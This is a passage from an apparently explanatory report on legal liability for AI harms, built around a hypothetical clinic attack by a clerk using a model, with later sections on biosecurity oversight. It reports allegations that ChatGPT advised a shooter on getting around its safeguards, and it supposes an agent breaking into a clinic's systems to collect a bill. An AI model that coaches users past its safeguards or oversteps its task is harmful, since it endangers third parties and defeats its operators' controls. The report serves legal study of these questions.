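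No victim of hacking or fraud appears to have sued a developer yet over a criminal's use of its model. The closest cases involve other harms to third parties. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman is suing over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT, which she fears he will use again to plan threats and violence against her. Women are also suing Elon Musk's AI company over sexual deepfakes that its chatbot, Grok, made of them. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge refused to pause or transfer that case.

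### Whether a developer owes strangers any care

Conway based the duty of care on a general rule of Florida law that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must reduce the risk or take precautions if they can control it. According to the complaint, Google employees had warned about the dangers of chatbots before Character Technologies released its app. Under Florida's rule, a developer almost certainly owes strangers some care, because developers know that people misuse models.

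Courts are more cautious about holding a company liable for failing to act. In Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, but nobody warned her, and the patient killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

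The Tumbler Ridge claimants need a court to extend that duty to a company that was not treating its customer as a patient. It helps the claimants that OpenAI's staff had read and flagged the customer's messages, but reports do not show that she had named a victim. A broad duty to report would also expose many people who write violent fiction, or who are merely angry, to police visits.

Jane Doe's claim of negligent entrustment is easier to fit into existing law. Someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk is liable for the crash because lending the car was itself careless. Keeping an account open after learning that its owner is stalking someone is similar. OpenAI told the court that it suspended the account the day it learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If that is right, the claim will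 depend on whether the company should have known earlier.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat needed liver transplants. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and a publisher has no duty to check them. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. They added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also count as a product.

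A model that identifies mushrooms from photographs could be classed as either information or an instrument. It gives information, as the encyclopedia did, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom relies on it as they would on an instrument.

Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check or the characters' imitation of human mannerisms, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions in its content. She drew on a Florida decision that treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where a driver hit someone. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether apps are products, and a California judge said Facebook was more like a service.

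The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a developer's choices in training and filtering affect what it will write. A lawyer can blame almost any harmful answer on the developer's failure to build a filter. That argument is more convincing when the lawyer identifies a control that would work across many conversations than when the lawyer only restates a complaint about one answer.

OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases. According to National Law Review, the product claims would fail if a court agreed. The suits would continue on their other claims, because a service provider can still be negligent.

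### When a safer design is worth its cost

A claimant attacking a design usually has to point to a better one that the maker could reasonably have used. For a model, that often means a stricter filter. Suppose that 10 million conversations about computer security include 1,000 from people planning attacks. A new filter would stop 800 of those and wrongly refuse 0.5% of the rest, or about 50,000 honest users. If each attack would have caused an average loss of $20,000, the filter prevents $16 million of harm. It is worth having as long as a wrongful refusal costs an honest user less than $320:

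$16,000,000 / 50,000 = $320

A student's loss of ten minutes is well below that figure, but a hospital engineer's loss in the middle of an attack may be far above it. If half of the blocked attackers switch to another model, the prevented harm falls to $8 million and the limit to $160. Developers hold most of the data a court would need for this calculation, so a claimant depends on the court to make them disclose it.

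### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Drug makers in the United States usually have to warn the prescribing doctor, not the patient. A federal appeals court named this the learned-intermediary rule in Sterling Drug v. Cornish (1966). Patients cannot get the drug without a doctor, who knows their history and can weigh the risk against the benefit. If the maker gave the doctor an adequate warning, a patient who never heard of the risk has no claim against the maker but may have a claim against the doctor. If the warning was inadequate, the patient must still show that a better one would have changed the doctor's decision.

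The rule does not apply when no doctor makes a decision. In Reyes v. Wyeth (1974), a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave a baby an oral polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. No doctor had considered the risk for that child, so the Fifth Circuit held that the manufacturer should have made sure her parents received a warning. In 1999 New Jersey's Supreme Court also refused to apply the rule to a manufacturer that had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women.

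A developer that supplies a diagnostic model to hospitals can use the rule as drug makers do, by telling doctors how often the model errs and for which patients. A general chat service is closer to the Texas clinic. In May 2026, the family of Samuel Nelson, a student, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT recommended a mixture of drugs on the day he overdosed and suggested adding another drug to it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). If so, the advice reached him without going through a doctor. A standard line telling users to see a doctor doesn't satisfy the rule, which depends on a doctor actually making the decision.

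The developer of a service open to everyone therefore has to warn novices directly, in words they understand. American drug makers face the same problem when they want to sell a prescription medicine over the counter, and regulators usually expect them to test whether ordinary people understand the label and can tell whether the medicine suits them. The British medical trial, in which people using a model did worse at naming a condition than people without one, looks like a failure of that kind of test. A developer that knows of such results will find it hard to argue that a general warning that the model can make mistakes is enough.

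### Buyers who already know the danger

Under the sophisticated-user rule, a supplier need not warn people who already know about a danger or should know because of their training. In Johnson v. American Standard (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician said that toxic gas from heated refrigerant had damaged his lungs. California's Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer because trained technicians could reasonably be expected to know about the gas, even if Johnson himself did not.

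A man who repairs his air conditioner with instructions from an AI model has no such training, so the defence fails against him. That may be a problem for the manufacturer as well as the developer. Once such repairs become common, a company that wrote its manual for technicians may have to foresee novices opening the unit, even though it hasn't changed its product.

The developer could answer that the man learned about the gas from its model. Conway noted that in Florida a claimant's knowledge of a risk defeats a claim for failure to warn, so a clear warning in the conversation would help the developer if the man read it. But if the model gave him each step and left out the danger, he lacked a technician's caution and needed a warning that a professional may not need.

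A related rule covers suppliers that sell through another firm. In Webb v. Special Electric (2016), a case about raw asbestos, California's Supreme Court allowed a supplier to leave warnings to a knowledgeable buyer if the supplier actually and reasonably relied on that buyer to pass them on. A developer can probably rely on a hospital with its own safety staff, but has less reason to rely on a small firm that resells the model to anyone with a credit card.

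### What would have happened without the model

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT gave the accused Florida gunman only facts available elsewhere and, in effect, that he could have planned the shooting without it. The attributable share is at best a starting point for deciding whether he could have.

The claimants in the Tumbler Ridge suits blame OpenAI partly for not calling the police. For that claim, they have to show that the police would have acted on a call and that their action would have prevented the shooting. If a jury saw a 60% chance that the police would have acted and a 70% chance that their action would have succeeded, each step would be more likely than not. But the chance of both would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, which is below the more than 50% that the claimants need.

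Proving those steps requires evidence from Canadian police officers and mental health workers. OpenAI argues that a California court cannot compel much of this evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The claimants can avoid part of this problem by relying on what ChatGPT did as well as on what OpenAI did not do. Mother Jones magazine has reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards. If the logs confirm that, a jury could ask how far she would have got without the help.

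### When the user is a criminal

In older cases, courts often treated a deliberate crime or a suicide as a new cause that relieved earlier careless parties of liability. Many courts now ask whether the later act was the very risk that made the earlier conduct careless. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot escape liability just because the stranger chose to steal. By the same reasoning, if a developer was careless because it left out safeguards against creating malicious software, a user's decision to attack someone with that software doesn't by itself relieve the developer of liability.

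Courts limit developers' liability for harm involving their products. In Modisette v. Apple (2018), a driver using Apple's video-calling app hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple should have locked the app for people who were driving. A California appeals court rejected the suit because Apple owed the family no duty and the connection between its design and the crash was too remote. AI developers will compare themselves to Apple, but the app did not help the driver hit the car, whereas a model that revises an attack plan step by step contributes much more directly to the harm.

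Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It does not protect anyone who was responsible, even in part, for creating that information. A chatbot's reply is new text from the developer's own model, and a Section 230 defence is very unlikely to work, according to National Law Review. It might succeed where a user wrote a defamatory post and the model only corrected the spelling.

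Claimants also avoid Section 230 by suing over design rather than the publishing of content, a shift described by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In a trial over addictive social media, the judge repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the court handled the First Amendment similarly, by distinguishing liability for content from liability for design.

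Character Technologies' main defense was free speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds considerable support for that defense in cases where courts dismissed claims that films, games or music had led someone to suicide or murder. Judge Conway declined to treat the chatbot's replies as speech at that stage, because she thought the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. She relied on a question Justice Barrett had raised in a social media case: whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a model to determine what to remove.

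*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. The criticism has some force because users have an interest in receiving the replies. But treating the replies as speech would not protect all of them, as the murder-manual case shows. A court could protect general information and still allow damages for instructions that a model tailored to a crime the user had described.

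### Laws that would settle the question

The European Union has settled more of these questions than American courts have. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A court can presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, a court can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. A third person's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

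Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property and data that they do not use solely for work. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper, the EU's highest court ruled that a printed column was not a defective product, although it wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a product giving bad information, and courts have yet to decide whether to treat such a case as one about a product or about information.

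In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people could sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, and developers could not use their contract terms to escape liability. Deployers that substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it could be liable as if they had developed it.

Other bills would protect developers that publish information about their models. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer from civil suits over errors when a professional uses its product for a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing the model and its design, and it would lose the shield if it acted recklessly. The bill adapts the learned-intermediary rule, and the shield would not apply when a novice asks the model directly.

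Illinois Senate Bill 3444, as introduced in 2026, would protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, even when no professional is involved. The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plan and reports. The clinic's $400,000 loss is far too small to be a critical harm, so the bill would not affect its claim.

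Publishing a plan is useful because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. But if publication alone shields the company from liability, the company is protected even if it doesn't follow the plan. A legislature could instead treat compliance with a published plan as evidence of care and let a claimant try to rebut it.

### Useful help and open models

The main argument for holding developers liable is that they can prevent the harm more easily than novices or victims can. A developer can test a model, add safeguards and fix a fault for every user at once, while a novice may not recognise a dangerous answer and a victim may never have heard of the service. Developers also earn money from users who lack expertise. If developers don't pay for the resulting accidents, victims do, and the price of the service will not reflect its risks.

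Opponents fear that damages will make companies refuse useful requests. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that lawsuits will extinguish the AI industry. That seems unlikely given the present size of the companies. A less obvious danger is that developers would pay damages for harmful answers but almost never for harmful refusals, since hardly anyone can sue because a chatbot declined to explain an eviction notice. Developers would then have reason to refuse more requests than the calculation about filters would justify, which would most hurt people who cannot afford a professional.

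After lawsuits drove vaccine manufacturers out of the market, Congress created a fund in 1986, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault. A similar fund for AI would be harder to run, because causation is less clear and many of the harms involve a criminal.

Open models, whose files anyone can download, are the hardest case. Their developers cannot read conversations, close accounts or recall copies, and users can remove the safeguards. These developers would always look careless if courts expected them to do what a chat service can. But releasing a model is a choice, and a developer that could foresee how people would use the files may owe more care before release because it can do so little afterwards.

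The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects a volunteer but not necessarily a company that releases a model to win customers. Volunteers and small laboratories are also the least able to insure against a large claim. Negligence suits these cases better than strict liability because it depends on what a particular developer could reasonably do.

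### The clinic's claim against the developer

The clinic would probably lose its claim against the developer. Duty is not the main obstacle, at least under a rule like Florida's, because malicious software is a foreseeable misuse of a model that writes code. The clerk's crime is not the main obstacle either, if the developer's carelessness was leaving out safeguards against that crime. A warning to the clerk would have achieved nothing, so the clinic must base its claim on the model's design or the developer's conduct.

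The developer made a component, and another firm sold the service. Conway let the component claim against Google proceed because the complaint alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and substantially helped to integrate it. The clinic would have to show that the model was defective when it left the developer, or that the developer helped to design the service the clerk used. If the firm that sold the service had switched off the developer's safeguards, the claim against the developer would be much weaker.

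The type of loss is an even bigger problem. Product liability traditionally covers injured people and damaged property, not lost income. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a recent New York federal court decision dismissing claims against the gambling company DraftKings because state law required a physical injury. The clinic would again have to persuade a court that its data was property. The federal computer crime statute would let it sue the clerk but expressly excludes suits for negligent software design. The EU directive would not help either, because the clinic is not an individual and uses its data for work.

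If a patient had died because the clinic's systems were down, the main obstacle would disappear. The family could sue over the death, in Europe or the United States, and ask a court to examine the same model and missing safeguard. They would still have to prove that the clerk could not have caused the outage without the model, and that the outage caused the death.

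## Dividing responsibility among user, deployer and developer

The clinic would struggle to win damages from either company, but suppose it succeeds against both and the clerk. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the clerk, 25% to the deployer and 15% to the developer. The clinic lost $400,000, and the clerk has no money. How much the clinic collects depends on the state's apportionment rules.

### How much the clinic collects

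Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the loss. The deployer pays $100,000 and the developer $60,000, so the clinic collects $160,000. The clerk owes the remaining $240,000, which the clinic will probably never recover.

Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect the full $400,000 from any defendant it chooses, and the defendants have to settle the rest among themselves. If the companies split the clerk's $240,000 in proportion to their own fault, the deployer takes on another $150,000 and the developer another $90,000. A defendant that can pay therefore ends up with

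loss × its own share / combined share of everyone who can pay

The deployer's share is $400,000 × 25 / 40, or $250,000, and the developer's is $150,000. Nguyen and colleagues found this proportional method in several state statutes and court decisions. In an Arizona case, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault paid 20% and 80%.

The clinic might collect everything from the developer, which probably has the most money. The developer could then claim $250,000 back from the deployer, in what lawyers call a claim for contribution. Alabama mostly bars such claims. They are also worthless against a bankrupt company, so a developer with 15% of the fault could end up bearing the entire loss:

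| Rule | Who can pay | Deployer bears | Developer bears | Clinic collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Both companies | $100,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Joint and several | Both companies | $250,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Several | Developer only | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several | Developer only | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

Seven states apply full joint and several liability, 14 apply several liability and 29 use a mixture, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026). In many of the mixed states, a defendant owes all the damages only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold such as 50%, and neither company's share does here. Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* explains that under California's Proposition 51, each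 defendant owes only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for pain. The clinic's restoration costs and lost income are economic damages, so a California court could make either company pay all of them.

The clinic's carelessness would also reduce what it could collect. Suppose it had kept no backups, and the jury assigned 20% of the fault to the clinic, 50% to the clerk, 20% to the deployer and 10% to the developer. The clinic would collect $120,000 under several liability and $320,000 under joint and several liability. Some laws spread the clerk's unpaid share over everyone else at fault, including the victim. The clinic's share would then rise from 20% to 40%, and it would collect $240,000. In the few states that still bar any careless victim from recovering, it would get nothing from the companies.

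### Blame and cost

Joint and several liability can shift the cost to the companies without changing the jury's view of who was to blame. The clerk is still 60% at fault but pays nothing, while the deployer bears 62.5% of the loss for 25% of the fault.

Punitive damages can have the same effect even where each defendant pays only its own share. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a Tesla that hit a parked car while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had taken his eyes off the road after dropping his phone. The jury found him 67% responsible and ordered Tesla to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal (2025).

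Tesla's share of the compensation is about a third of the total loss of roughly $129 million, because jurors assigned it 33% of the fault. The punitive damages were for Tesla's own conduct, so the driver's share of the fault did not reduce them. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is pending. In July a coalition of business groups urged the appeals court to reject any duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

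### A criminal beside a careless company

The clerk meant to do harm, whereas the Miami driver was only careless. Courts disagree about whether a jury may compare a deliberate wrong with a careless one.

*The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) discusses a Nebraska case in which Teena Brandon reported a rape to the county sheriff, who made no effort to arrest the attackers. Within a week, the same men murdered Brandon. A trial judge found the county negligent but assigned 85% of the $80,000 in non-economic damages to the murderers, leaving the county to pay about $17,000 in all. Nebraska's Supreme Court reversed the division because state law did not allow a court to divide damages between deliberate and careless defendants.

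Most courts that had faced the question by 2003 also refused to compare a criminal's fault with that of a party who had a duty to guard against the crime, though a growing minority allowed it. Bublick objects that comparison can cancel that duty. The criminal will nearly always look much worse than the sheriff, landlord or software company that had the duty, and a company that pays only its own share of the damages has little reason to take the duty seriously.

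Utah lets jurors divide fault between a negligent party and an intentional wrongdoer. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), a firm that ran homes for disabled people had hired a man whose previous employer had dismissed him for sexual abuse. He then assaulted a visiting child. The Utah Supreme Court held that the firm owed the child a duty of care, but that jurors could assign a share of the fault to the abuser even though the parents had dropped him from the suit. Utah has also abolished joint and several liability and contribution, so the clinic could collect at most $160,000 under Utah law.

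The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the successor to the summary that contains section 299A, offers a compromise. Jurors may compare the two kinds of fault, but a defendant that failed to protect someone from the *specific* risk of a deliberate wrong must also cover the wrongdoer's share. If that rule applied to the clinic's case, the deployer would owe up to 85% of the loss, or $340,000, and the developer up to 75%, or $300,000, though the clinic could not collect more than $400,000 in total. The companies would reply that the rule suits those who undertake to protect someone, such as a security firm, and that neither company promised the clinic anything.

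The Restatement is less convincing when the wrongdoer can pay. Its rules let a deliberate wrongdoer claim contribution from careless defendants. If the clerk inherited money and paid the clinic in full, the clerk could claim $160,000 from the companies. Bublick finds this hard to justify in most cases where the wrongdoer intended the harm.

### When jurors want to blame the model

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) would bar all three defendants from arguing that the model acted on its own.

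The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) mentions no defendant who had won with the defence that the law now bars. Its example of an attempt is Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. Two industry groups objected that the bill might also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but the enacted version expressly allows all three. The companies can therefore still blame the clerk or each other, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

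AB 316 does not specify how jurors should redistribute the fault they would have given the AI. Nguyen and colleagues describe three mock jurors who had each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company running the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI itself. When they had to reassign the AI's share, one moved all of it to the company and another spread it proportionally among the other parties. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%. On a loss of $400,000, the third juror's change would cost the victim another $60,000.

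When the AI was removed as a party, some of its blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed it. Part of this is arithmetic, because the remaining shares have to grow. After allowing for that, the victim or user still gained blame in 26 of 95 verdicts.

One remedy is to treat the model like an employee, because courts add an employee's share of the fault to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case, an employee's 19% and the employer's 45% added up to 64%, putting the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest a narrow exception that would make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. Their mock jurors rarely moved a party across a threshold after learning its financial consequences, so the researchers saw little risk that juries would undermine such a rule.

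### Contracts and insurance

The clerk accepted the chat service's terms of use, which probably banned malicious software and may have included a promise to cover the company's losses. That promise is worth nothing if the clerk has no money. The terms do not bind the clinic.

The contract between the deployer and the developer may matter more than the jury's percentages. If the deployer has promised to cover all the developer's losses from claims by the deployer's customers (an indemnity), the deployer ends up bearing all $400,000. If the contract instead caps what the developer owes the deployer at $50,000, and the cap covers contribution, a deployer that has paid the clinic can recover only that amount and bears $350,000. Small firms usually have to accept a large developer's standard terms, so the deciding clause may never have been negotiated. Even with an indemnity, the clinic can still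 sue the developer, which would then depend on the deployer having enough money to reimburse it.

Colorado's 2026 law on AI in decisions about people voids such clauses when they would protect a company from the consequences of its own discrimination, according to the law firm Finnegan. It also requires courts to divide liability for discrimination between developer and deployer by relative fault. A developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend. These rules would not help the clinic, because its claim does not involve discrimination.

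Insurance spreads a loss among customers who pay premiums. The clerk's insurer would almost certainly refuse to pay for deliberate harm. The companies may also lack cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers used to cover AI risks implicitly, for example through policies for data breaches or software errors. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies.

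One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries, such as those from advertising, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Some insurers exclude any loss that involves AI, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*. An uninsured deployer is more likely to go bankrupt, in which case the developer could owe the full $400,000 under joint and several liability, or the clinic could be left with $60,000 under several liability.

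The clinic may have its own cyber insurance. If the insurer pays the $400,000, it can usually take over the clinic's claim and sue the companies itself. The dispute over how to divide responsibility would then be between businesses that can afford to litigate.

### Who could prevent the attack most cheaply

These rules show who pays but don't settle who should. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the loss should fall on whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it.

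The clerk could have avoided this loss at no cost by not sending the file. But the threat of damages does little to deter someone who has no money, so a court would have to look for the next cheapest way to prevent the attack. Suppose offline backups cost a clinic $6,000 a year, and one clinic in 100 suffers such an attack each year. Clinics would then spend $600,000 for each attack whose damage the backups reduced. If the deployer pays $80,000 a year for a reviewer who reads flagged conversations and stops two attacks a year, preventing each attack costs $40,000. On these invented figures, the deployer should bear the loss.

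However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book that applies the economics of accident law to AI, warns that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in doing so. If only the deployer paid, the developer would have less reason to fix a weakness that affects every firm using its model, and the clinic would have less reason to keep backups. Joint and several liability with proportional shares exposes both companies to the loss, and reducing the clinic's damages for its own carelessness gives it a reason to take care.

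Reinier Kraakman, another legal scholar, asked in a 1986 article when the law should punish a third party for failing to stop somebody else's wrong. He called such a third party a gatekeeper, as an accountant is when a company needs an audit before it can sell shares. He thought gatekeeper liability made sense under four conditions:

- Ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoers.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop them.
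- The gatekeeper can stop them reliably, even if they look for a way round.
- The gatekeeper can detect them at a reasonable cost.

Having to pay damages will not deter the clerk, though prison might. The deployer has some reason to stop attacks, since they could hurt its reputation, but it also earns money from every subscriber it keeps.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. A company cannot sell shares without an auditor, but someone refused by one chat service can try another or download an open model. Liability is therefore most useful when commercial services are much better at the task than open models, and it becomes less useful as open models catch up. The fourth condition favours holding the deployer liable rather than the developer, because the deployer holds the clerk's account and may already have alerts about it.

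### How much care to expect from a developer

In *AI Malpractice*, law professor Bryan Choi (2024) considers whether people who build AI should meet a professional's standard of care, as doctors do. Choi thinks strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, is most appropriate for now because AI is still new to ordinary life. Later, Choi thinks, courts should use the malpractice standard for questions that need judgement and on which experts disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where experts have agreed on a baseline. Sharma (2025) goes further and wants AI engineering to become a profession.

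Under strict liability, the clinic would not need to find out what the developer's engineers knew or decided. Under the malpractice standard, it would need an expert to testify that no competent developer would have released the model with those safeguards, and most people with that knowledge work for a handful of companies. The developer could still win by showing that a respected minority of its peers would have done the same. It would be odd for a standard meant for experts to protect a developer that made expertise easier to get. It would be fairer if courts treated simple measures, such as testing whether a reworded request gets past a refusal, as a settled part of the standard of care.

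Gabriel Weil, another law professor, worries about disasters too large for any company to pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* sets out his view that courts should treat developing the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, which carries strict liability. But liability gives a developer no extra reason to avoid a disaster larger than one that would already bankrupt it. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases, so that developers pay for the risk of such disasters before they happen.

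A flaw might have a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, of which the developer could pay only $100 billion. The expected value of the unpaid $900 billion is $900 billion / 10,000, or $90 million. If the same flaw has a 1-in-10 chance of first causing a small accident, a court could charge the developer for that expected harm by adding $900 million in punitive damages to the small case, because 0.1 × $900 million is $90 million.

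The clerk's attack would be such a case only if the weakness the clerk used could also have let someone cause a disaster, for example by attacking a power grid. The clinic would have to prove probabilities that experts can hardly estimate, and the award would be 2,250 times its loss. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation (Tesla's were just under five times), so Weil's proposal would probably face a constitutional challenge.

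Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the risks developers create for other people. This argument is persuasive where a claimant can trace the harm to a developer, but the clinic would find that difficult.

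### The model's act and the nearest human

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that a rule requiring intent might leave nobody liable for what AI does, because a model has no purposes that a court can judge as it would a person's. They propose that courts hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards such as reasonable care. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to people or companies, without making the AI a legal person.

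Neither approach adds much in the clerk's case, because the clerk supplied the intent. They would matter more if the clerk had told an agent to collect an unpaid bill from the clinic, and the agent had broken into the clinic's systems to do so. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the clinic would ask whether the clerk had been careless in setting up the agent and whether the companies had been careless in supplying it. Under Gervais and Nay's, a court might also treat the break-in as deliberate and decide whose act it was. Developers would probably answer that nobody could have predicted the agent's method. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a system's opacity should not excuse them.

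When no one has committed a crime, the blame is likely to fall on whoever was closest to the event. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include pilots and operators who took the blame for failures in automated systems they had limited control over.

The deployer's reviewer might be in that position, but the clerk is not, because the clerk wanted the harm. Suppose the reviewer had 600 alerts to read that day and closed the one about the clinic in 20 seconds. The reviewer made the last mistake, but managers had set the workload. A court that followed Elish would also consider the staffing decision and could give the company a larger share than 25%. Not every blamed operator is a crumple zone. The Miami driver had taken his eyes off the road, and jurors could reasonably hold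 him mainly responsible while still blaming Tesla.

### The case for leaving responsibility with the user

The strongest argument for leaving responsibility with the user is that the clerk chose to make the clinic's systems fail, which nobody at either company wanted. An untrained adult knows as well as an expert does that shutting down a clinic is wrong, so a model's help with the technique doesn't reduce the clerk's responsibility. The general rule in American law, which the Utah Supreme Court restated in *Graves*, is that nobody has to control what others do unless a special relationship creates that duty.

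Making companies pay for their users' crimes also hurts honest customers, who would face more refusals, higher prices and less privacy. On this view, the clerk's poverty is a reason to help the clinic but not to blame anyone else. The clinic could insure itself, and it knows better than any software company how much an outage would cost.

When the user cannot pay for the damage, the victim bears the loss. If the victim is a clinic, its insurance premiums would then subsidise the chat service. Insurance also works better for lost income than for a patient who dies during an outage. The argument that users are responsible because they chose to act applies to companies too, since people there chose which safeguards to build and which alerts to read.

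The strength of the case for holding the user responsible therefore depends on what each company did. It is strong for a developer that tested its safeguards, supplied them to a firm it had no reason to distrust, and never heard of the clerk. But a deployer whose reviewer read a message naming the clinic and left the account open made a choice about this particular attack, so the case is weak there and a 25% share for the deployer might be too small.

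## Overseeing dangerous research when anyone can attempt it

Victims receive damages only after they are harmed, and no company could cover the losses from a pandemic. Governments therefore try to prevent the most dangerous biology by reviewing experiments before scientists do them. Those reviews apply to researchers who have grants or belong to institutions, so they don't reach a novice working at home with a chat service.

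### How officials choose what to review

Federal agencies fund far more biology than any committee could read closely. Over the years, American policy has used five things to decide which work deserves a closer look:

- who pays for it
- which germ or toxin it uses
- what the experiment could produce
- how dangerous the scientist in charge thinks it is
- what a committee at the scientist's institution thinks

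The scientist's own assessment matters most, because the committee mainly examines work that a scientist has flagged. Under the U.S. government's policy of July 2026, a new independent board may audit scientists' statements that their work is not risky, but no more than a quarter of them each year.

An institution with federal life-science funding must also look for risky work funded by others and report it to its main funding agency once a year. The rule covers a privately funded project at a state university, but not one in a garage.

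### From a list of germs to a judgement about consequences

American policy on overseeing dangerous biological research began in 2012, after two research groups had altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. The policy applied only to projects that involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins and at least one of seven kinds of experimental effect. A 2014 policy made universities set up review committees. Guidance in 2017 added a review by the funding department for work on germs that might cause a pandemic. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined these rules and widened the list of agents, with the changes to take effect a year later.

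President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to start. The order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed by mid-September without a new policy. The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, supersedes all four earlier documents.

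The new policy covers any germ or toxin that can cause harm, instead of using a list of agents. It names seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one. If a project is intended to produce one of these outcomes or runs a substantial risk of it, and serious harm to society could follow, it cannot receive federal money. If a project merely could lead to one of them, the scientist and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan for preventing that outcome. The independent board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation.

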